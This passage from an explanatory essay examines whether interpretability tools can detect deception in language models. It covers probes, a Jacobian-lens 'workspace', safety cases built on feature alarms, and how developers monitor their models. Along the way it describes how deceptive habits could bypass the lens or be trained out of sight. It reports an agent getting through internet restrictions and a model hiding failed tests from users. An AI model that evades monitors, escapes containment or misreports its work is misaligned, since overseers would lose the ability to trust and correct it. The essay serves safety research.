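With t = 0.96 and f = 0.01, the chance of deception falls from 10% to about 0.5%. With t = 0.732, it falls to about 3%. With the Bird Labs figures for free users, where t and f are both 0.02, it stays at 10%. Asking the question a hundred times wouldn't help, because the probe would fail for the same reason each time. The calculation depends on t for the kind of deception that might be present, and no existing test can measure that value.

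Even a positive finding can mislead. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of researchers who edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to reach the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the researchers seemed to have replaced one fact with another. Later work suggested that the edit had only drowned out the original fact. If the prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome. Somebody who tried to edit a deceptive mechanism out of a model could similarly believe they had removed it when it was still there.

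One reply to Nanda is that a developer who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, without having to prove that the rest contained no deception. But nobody is close to understanding 99.9% of a model, and with current methods the loss in ability would be large, as it was when GPT-4 ran on a dictionary's reconstructions. Nanda also doubts that the part kept would be safe, because the exact strengths of the features could carry information nobody had noticed, and many pieces that make sense separately could combine into something harmful.

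Others argue that a complete inspection may not be necessary. If each generation of models helps to align the next, it may be enough to know whether the amount of deception is high and rising or low and falling. This seems a more realistic use for an imperfect detector, provided its error rate stays the same from one generation to the next. But it may not, since Cooney and colleagues' detectors worked better on more capable models. A developer might then see more flagged lies simply because the detector had improved.

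A third reply is that if a safe model and a dangerous one behave identically in every test, only their internals could tell them apart. This is true, and it means interpretability may be necessary, but it doesn't show that interpretability will work. In theory, some planted behaviour can be infeasible to detect even with full access to the weights.

### A small workspace for reasoning

An analyst would have much less to examine if deliberate deception had to pass through one small, readable part of the network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July 2026, makes this possibility worth taking seriously. Gurnee and colleagues look for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They compare these concepts to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes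 information available throughout the brain.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. It averages this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that points strongly along the direction for "spider" tends to make the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the relevant layers. The J-space is the set of all activations that small combinations of these directions can produce.

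Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer on 70% of 50 similar questions.

The researchers also tested whether the rest of the activations could change the model's answers. For 90 questions, they found a direction for the unspoken concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part usually had only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. The outside part's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space activity at its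 original level, so most of its effect also passed through the J-space.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations overall. A feature dictionary that explained 90% of the variance could therefore, in principle, leave out the entire J-space, and with it most of what the model uses for this kind of reasoning.

The J-space has one labelled direction per token, so for this part of the network an inspector would already have something like the complete, labelled list that an enumerative argument needs. Some of what it reveals is directly relevant to deception. In a model trained to please biased reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias", and in one inclined to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". When a model played a character other than Claude, the lens showed "fictional", which could help an inspector tell a character's lines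 from a lie to the user.

### Would deception have to pass through it?

There is a reasonable case that deliberate deception would depend on the J-space, because it resembles the multi-step reasoning that does. To deceive somebody deliberately, a model has to work out what they know, what they would conclude from a given answer, and how that serves its aim. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active J-space directions over a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. According to Anthropic's own summary, Claude still interacted normally without its J-space but lost its higher-order abilities.

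However, the suppressed model kept many other abilities, such as classifying the sentiment of a text, answering multiple-choice questions and recalling simple facts. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model said the language was French when asked to name it, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The information it needed to continue in Spanish had reached the output by another route.

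A deceptive habit could also use such a route. A model that had learned to leave failed tests out of its reports might do so as automatically as it continues a Spanish text. A guarantee limited to deliberate deception could exclude habits, but the boundary between the two is unclear. Judging whether the user already knows about a failure might be a simple classification, of the kind a model can still do without the J-space. The model could then hide failures only from users who don't know about them, which would look deliberate, and none of this would appear in the lens.

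Written reasoning could also reduce a model's need for the J-space. Suppressing the J-space hurt performance on maths problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. A deceptive plan in those written steps would be easy to read, unless the model had learned to disguise it.

The lens is incomplete, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it shows little that is interpretable in the first third of the network, either because nothing is there or because the method fails at that depth. It also relies on an average over ordinary text, which may not reflect the effects of a mechanism that acts only in rare circumstances.

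A model may also have some control over what appears in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a concept, the concept appeared much less often than when they told the models to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. Training models to keep suspicious words out of the lens might therefore produce models that deceive by other means.

The audits show that deceptive aims can leave traces in the J-space. To show that deceptive aims must leave such traces, researchers would need to take models known to deceive deliberately, block the relevant J-space activity, and find that the deception stops every time. In the experiment with unspoken concepts, 6% of the swaps still worked despite the blocking, even though the researchers knew exactly what to block.

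## What interpretability adds to a safety case

Evidence that falls short of a guarantee can still help a developer decide whether to release a model. Other industries make such decisions with a safety case, a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI systems should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and that a safety case is one way to do so.

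The argument in a safety case is structured as a tree. The top claim is about one system in one setting, such as "this coding assistant will not sabotage the company's software". The smaller claims below it together imply it. In this example, they might be that a monitor flags suspicious code, that engineers review flagged code before it runs, and that the assistant can't interfere with the monitor. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and a critic can challenge any of them. If the assistant could switch off the monitor, even excellent evidence for the other two claims would not support the top claim.

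Interpretability could support more than one branch of the tree. A 2024 post by Anthropic splits the risk from a misaligned model, meaning one with harmful aims, into two factors:

P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

If the first factor were 10% and the second 1%, the risk would be 1 in 1,000. Interpretability might lower the first by revealing a model's goals, or the second by detecting a harmful plan before the model carries it out.

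### A safety case built on features

In the same post, Roger Grosse sketches three safety cases for a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and fool its testers. The first is based on mechanistic interpretability. Grosse writes as an imaginary developer whose experiments all went well, so the evidence is hypothetical, and he doesn't think any of the three fully succeeds.

The imaginary developer worries about three kinds of sabotage. The model might harm the organisation over many interactions, for instance by adding subtle vulnerabilities to code. It might behave well only during tests, or it might undermine the oversight procedures it takes part in.

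To address the first and last of these, the developer claims that the model can't carry out such sabotage without setting off an alarm. The developer trains feature dictionaries on every layer, lists human concepts related to sabotage, and looks for matching features. A weaker model labels the features, and researchers also record which ones become active when they instruct or push the model to misbehave. They sort the matches by how alarming they are. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, may be active in harmless text, so the developer only watches for patterns. Features of high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in normal use, so the system ends the session if one is. If this happens more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

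The developer supports this claim with three models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Some feature of concern has to be active whenever these models misbehave. The features also have to be inactive in harmless situations, and switching them off has to prevent the harm. Even a perfect result would be weak evidence, because three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that works on only 37% of such models. The test models might also differ from a model that became misaligned on its own. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors that did well on lies models were prompted to tell did much worse on lies models were trained to tell.

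To address misbehaviour that appears only outside tests, the developer claims that the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being watched. To check this, researchers tell the model that it is talking to a real person and that nobody is monitoring. They then strengthen a feature that seems to track whether the model treats a statement as true, and see whether the model misbehaves or reveals abilities it had hidden. They repeat the experiment after telling the model that it is being tested. Grosse warns that strengthening a feature could put the network into such an unusual state that the model notices something odd or behaves abnormally.

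This argument requires less than the enumerative one. Features don't have to be the network's real units, and the list doesn't have to be complete, as long as dangerous reasoning triggers at least one alarm. But it supports only a claim of form (c), about the probability of undetected sabotage. Grosse thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety is probably infeasible.

A dictionary may still miss features. Grosse's developer argues that a deliberately planted backdoor, which makes a model misbehave in one specific context, takes fewer training examples to create than any misalignment that arises naturally. A dictionary that could learn the features behind such a backdoor should therefore also learn those behind natural misalignment. Suppose a backdoor takes m examples and a dictionary needs k examples of a feature to learn it. If researchers train the dictionary on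 a fraction f of the model's training data, that fraction will include about fm of the backdoor examples, so f must be at least about k/m.

With m = 1,000 and k = 100, a tenth of the data would be enough. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a tenth is a trillion tokens, 25 times as many as Gao and colleagues used for their GPT-4 dictionary. If k is larger than m, even the whole training set is too small. Nobody knows the real values for a current model, and Grosse acknowledges that they might make the plan impractical.

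The final check is a contest in which a red team builds misaligned models and a blue team tries to catch them using the whole procedure. In the sketch, the blue team always wins. Grosse isn't sure what a developer should conclude if the blue team lost one round, improved its methods, and then won every later round. The improvements might work only on the kinds of models the red team knows how to make.

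### Features that are almost never active

Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find the features of high concern, which by design are almost never active on ordinary data. A dictionary can learn only features that occur in its training data, and the usual labelling methods need examples of a feature being active. The features that matter most to this safety case are therefore the least likely to be in the dictionary or to be labelled correctly.

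To get around this, researchers would need examples of terrible behaviour. They could train the dictionary on an earlier version of the model that hasn't had safety training, or on transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model didn't write. They could also tell the model to misbehave, but a developer would want it to refuse catastrophic instructions. For features of moderate concern, low-stakes examples might be enough. A feature learned while the model plays a dishonest car salesman might also be active when the model vouches for code that contains a backdoor. All these approaches depend on a feature meaning the same thing in deployment as it did in the data. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to make this likely, but not enough to be highly confident.

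Grosse agreed that this was an open problem and suggested that the alarm might need to combine features, going off when a feature for harmful intent is active and a feature that attributes the thoughts to a fictional character is not. This would also help with a problem he had raised himself, that a feature for harmful intent would presumably be active whenever the model writes about Voldemort. But the alarm would then fail to go off if the model treated a real task as a story. Models sometimes seem to treat a test as role-play, so they might make the same mistake about real events.

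The Jacobian lens avoids part of the labelling problem because each of its directions is labelled with a token, even if that direction is never active in a sample. But a token such as "secretly" has many harmless uses, so it couldn't serve as an alarm that ends a session.

The rule about rolling back to a weaker model also requires a false alarm rate below 5 in a billion sessions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a threshold for their probe that was meant to flag 1% of honest answers. At that rate, a billion honest answers would produce 10 million alarms. By the rule of 3, showing in advance that the rate is below 5 in a billion would take 600 million harmless sessions without an alarm.

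### Between the network and the world

A proof about a network concerns the numbers it outputs. Whether those outputs cause harm also depends on the software that acts on them, the permissions that software has, and the people who read the results. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. An analyst might have learned from the weights that the agent would look for a gap, but not that the restrictions had one.

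*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) gives the simpler example of an agent that consults a recipe book and follows its instructions. The agent's behaviour depends on the book, which is not in the weights, so a universal claim about the agent would have to hold for every book it might open.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), is an attempt to include the world in the guarantee. The proposal has three parts. A world model W describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification φ states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which anyone can check, that the system π meets the specification. In a probabilistic version, the certificate would establish that

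P_W(φ | π) ≥ 1 − ε

In other words, if the world behaves as W describes, the chance of an unacceptable outcome is at most ε.

Interpretability could most plausibly help the verifier, as it does on a small scale in compact proofs. It might also contribute to the world model. Segerie discusses "microscope AI", in which people study what a network has learned about the world instead of letting it act. But a network can be wrong about the world, and any proof based on its beliefs would inherit the mistakes. Interpretability would help least with the specification, because people have to decide which outcomes are acceptable. At most, it could supply terms that refer to the network's internals, such as "belief".

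One objection to the programme is that no proof can show that W matches reality. If the model of OpenAI's research cluster had left out the gap in the internet restrictions, a valid certificate would not have stopped the agent from getting out. Another objection is that nobody can specify harm or deception as precisely as a reactor's maximum temperature. The verifier is also far from ready, since Hadad and colleagues could certify circuits only in small image networks.

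These objections are much weaker for a narrow system, such as a network that controls a valve in a plant with well-understood physics. For a general-purpose language model, all three parts are still missing in 2026.

### Many copies of one network

Developers run many copies of a model at once, and the copies may read one another's messages. A proof of a claim of form (a) shows that no input in the set X leads to a bad output. It covers a group of copies only if every message they send one another is also in X. If X contains only ordinary user requests, a message from another copy may fall outside it.

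Outputs that are acceptable individually can also cause harm in combination. A thousand copies of a network could crash a website even if each sent a reasonable number of requests. No statement about one network's response to one input would rule this out, because no single response is bad.

Copies also share their weaknesses. If two independent reviewers each miss one attack in 100, both will miss only about one in 10,000. Two copies of the same model may miss exactly the same attacks, so the second copy could add nothing. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now tests its strongest models in teams, which try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries, and contact agents that should be isolated from them.

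### How developers use internal evidence

Evidence from inside models already plays a part in release decisions, though a much smaller one than in Grosse's sketch. In its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One copy of the model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

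The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its answers didn't mention it. An auditor who read only those answers would have missed this. But training rewards descriptions only for helping to rebuild the vector, not explicitly for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

If researchers know that a model recognises tests, they can try to suppress that recognition. In work on Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, and the model behaved deceptively more often. This resembles Grosse's experiment with the truth feature. Suppressing this recognition may be the most useful thing interpretability currently adds to a safety case, because it helps correct a known weakness in behavioural tests.

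Anthropic's overall verdicts are still judgments. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", a rating that had been "very low" until shortly before. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) attributes the change to greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating therefore changed because of models' behaviour rather than a discovery about their internals. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores yet on an automated audit of its behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios, but that Anthropic's alignment testing still has limits.

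Outside evaluators haven't filled the gap. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested Opus 5.5 before its release to see how much it might speed up AI research, but did not try to assess its alignment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz reviews the card for a later model and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low, but complains that such ratings come down to "vibes".

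Anthropic had previously written a longer argument about a single model, in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses the work, which took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The 60-page report covers nine representative pathways to catastrophe. This list has the same weakness as a list of features, since it leaves out any pathway nobody thought of.

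OpenAI uses evidence from inside its models mainly to monitor them while they run. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on the model's activations as the first layer of this monitoring. The next layers are, in order, a model that reviews what the agent did, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the classifiers check every token the model produces. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. In August 2026, OpenAI extended the monitoring requirement to all use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools.

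This is close to Grosse's alarm, except that a probe only has to decide which sessions deserve a closer look. False alarms use some computing time but don't end anybody's session, so OpenAI can tolerate many more of them and set the threshold lower to miss less.

In September 2026, OpenAI went further and proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), the guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and do not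 cover deployment. Activation probes would come under monitoring. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a process, but it still relied heavily on containment during training because it could not yet fully trust its models' alignment.

The guidelines also share a precaution with Grosse's sketch. OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's written reasoning, and Grosse's developer never uses the feature dictionary in training. In both cases, rewarding a model for looking harmless could teach it to hide the evidence.

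Neither company claims a guarantee. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's guidelines a good aspirational list, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The list can still lead to decisions. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in alignment tests. Among other problems, it was not always honest with users about what it had done, much like a coding model that leaves a failed test out of its report.

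### How much of a model should researchers try to explain?

Some researchers still want a nearly complete account of how models work. Olah hoped for a full set of features, Bushnaq and colleagues hope to merge explanations of single prompts until they cover a whole model, and ARC wants explanations that only a computer would read. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was optimistic in 2025 about having an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The case for this ambition is that a partial account can't support a universal claim, and that researchers keep finding more structure inside networks than they had reason to expect.

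An explanation of a model may have to be nearly complete to support a safety case. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written debate between AI safety researchers, one participant estimated that replacing GPT-4 with an explanation that preserved less than 98% of its performance, relative to a very simple baseline, would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5. Everything that made GPT-4 more capable than GPT-3.5 could then be in the missing 2%. An explanation that preserved 90% might cover only abilities that nobody was worried about.

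Another participant replied that the safety-relevant difference between the two models probably comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right, not from a small improvement everywhere. If so, explaining those places might be enough. But they were pessimistic about enumerative safety, which they thought would need something like 99.9%. What they considered one of the best explanations of a single attention head preserved 77% of that head's contribution, and a stricter version of it preserved only 30–40%.

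A second group, including Nanda, wants interpretability to be one layer of protection among several, and OpenAI's monitoring works this way. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail in different cases. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's text misses 10% of deceptive sessions and a probe misses 27%. If their failures are independent, only 2.7% of deceptive sessions will get past both. If the probe misses everything the text monitor misses, the figure stays at 10%. A probe can respond to something the model never writes down, which is some reason to expect different failures. But developers can measure the overlap only on deception they already know about.

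The most sceptical researchers think trying to reverse-engineer networks is misguided. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind would fit in about a kilobyte, a billion times less. They argue that compressing a model this much would lose the unusual cases, which account for much of the danger.

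They also point to past interpretability findings that weakened or failed when the inputs changed. In a 2021 study, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT. When they used a different set of sentences, the neuron seemed to respond to something else. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components that seemed to carry out one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Those components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

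The argument about size is strongest against explanations that a person has to understand as a whole. It is weaker against compact proofs or ARC's programme, where a computer checks the explanation, which can be enormous. Hendrycks and Hiscott still accept internal evidence. They favour representation engineering, which works with broad patterns of activity across many neurons, for example to try to make a model more honest, without tracing its circuits. Much of what developers now use, including activation probes, is closer to this than to reverse engineering. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". That understates the value of Anthropic's later audits, but nobody has yet fully reverse-engineered a large model.

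Segerie objects mainly to the enumerative argument itself. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous objects, and knowing about each atom in a substance doesn't reveal whether the substance is poisonous. Segerie sees the danger in broader abilities, such as hacking or flattery, and in how a model interacts with its surroundings. A model might also form a plan to deceive only when a situation calls for it, so an earlier inspection would find no such plan. Claims about circuits address part of this objection because a circuit describes how features combine, but they don't cover combinations that involve other copies of the model, tools or people.

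Segerie also predicted that if a developer ever found deception in one of its models, the discovery would more likely come from ordinary prompting than from interpretability alone. GPT-6.1 Astra fits that prediction. But prompting can't reveal deception that a model hides during tests.
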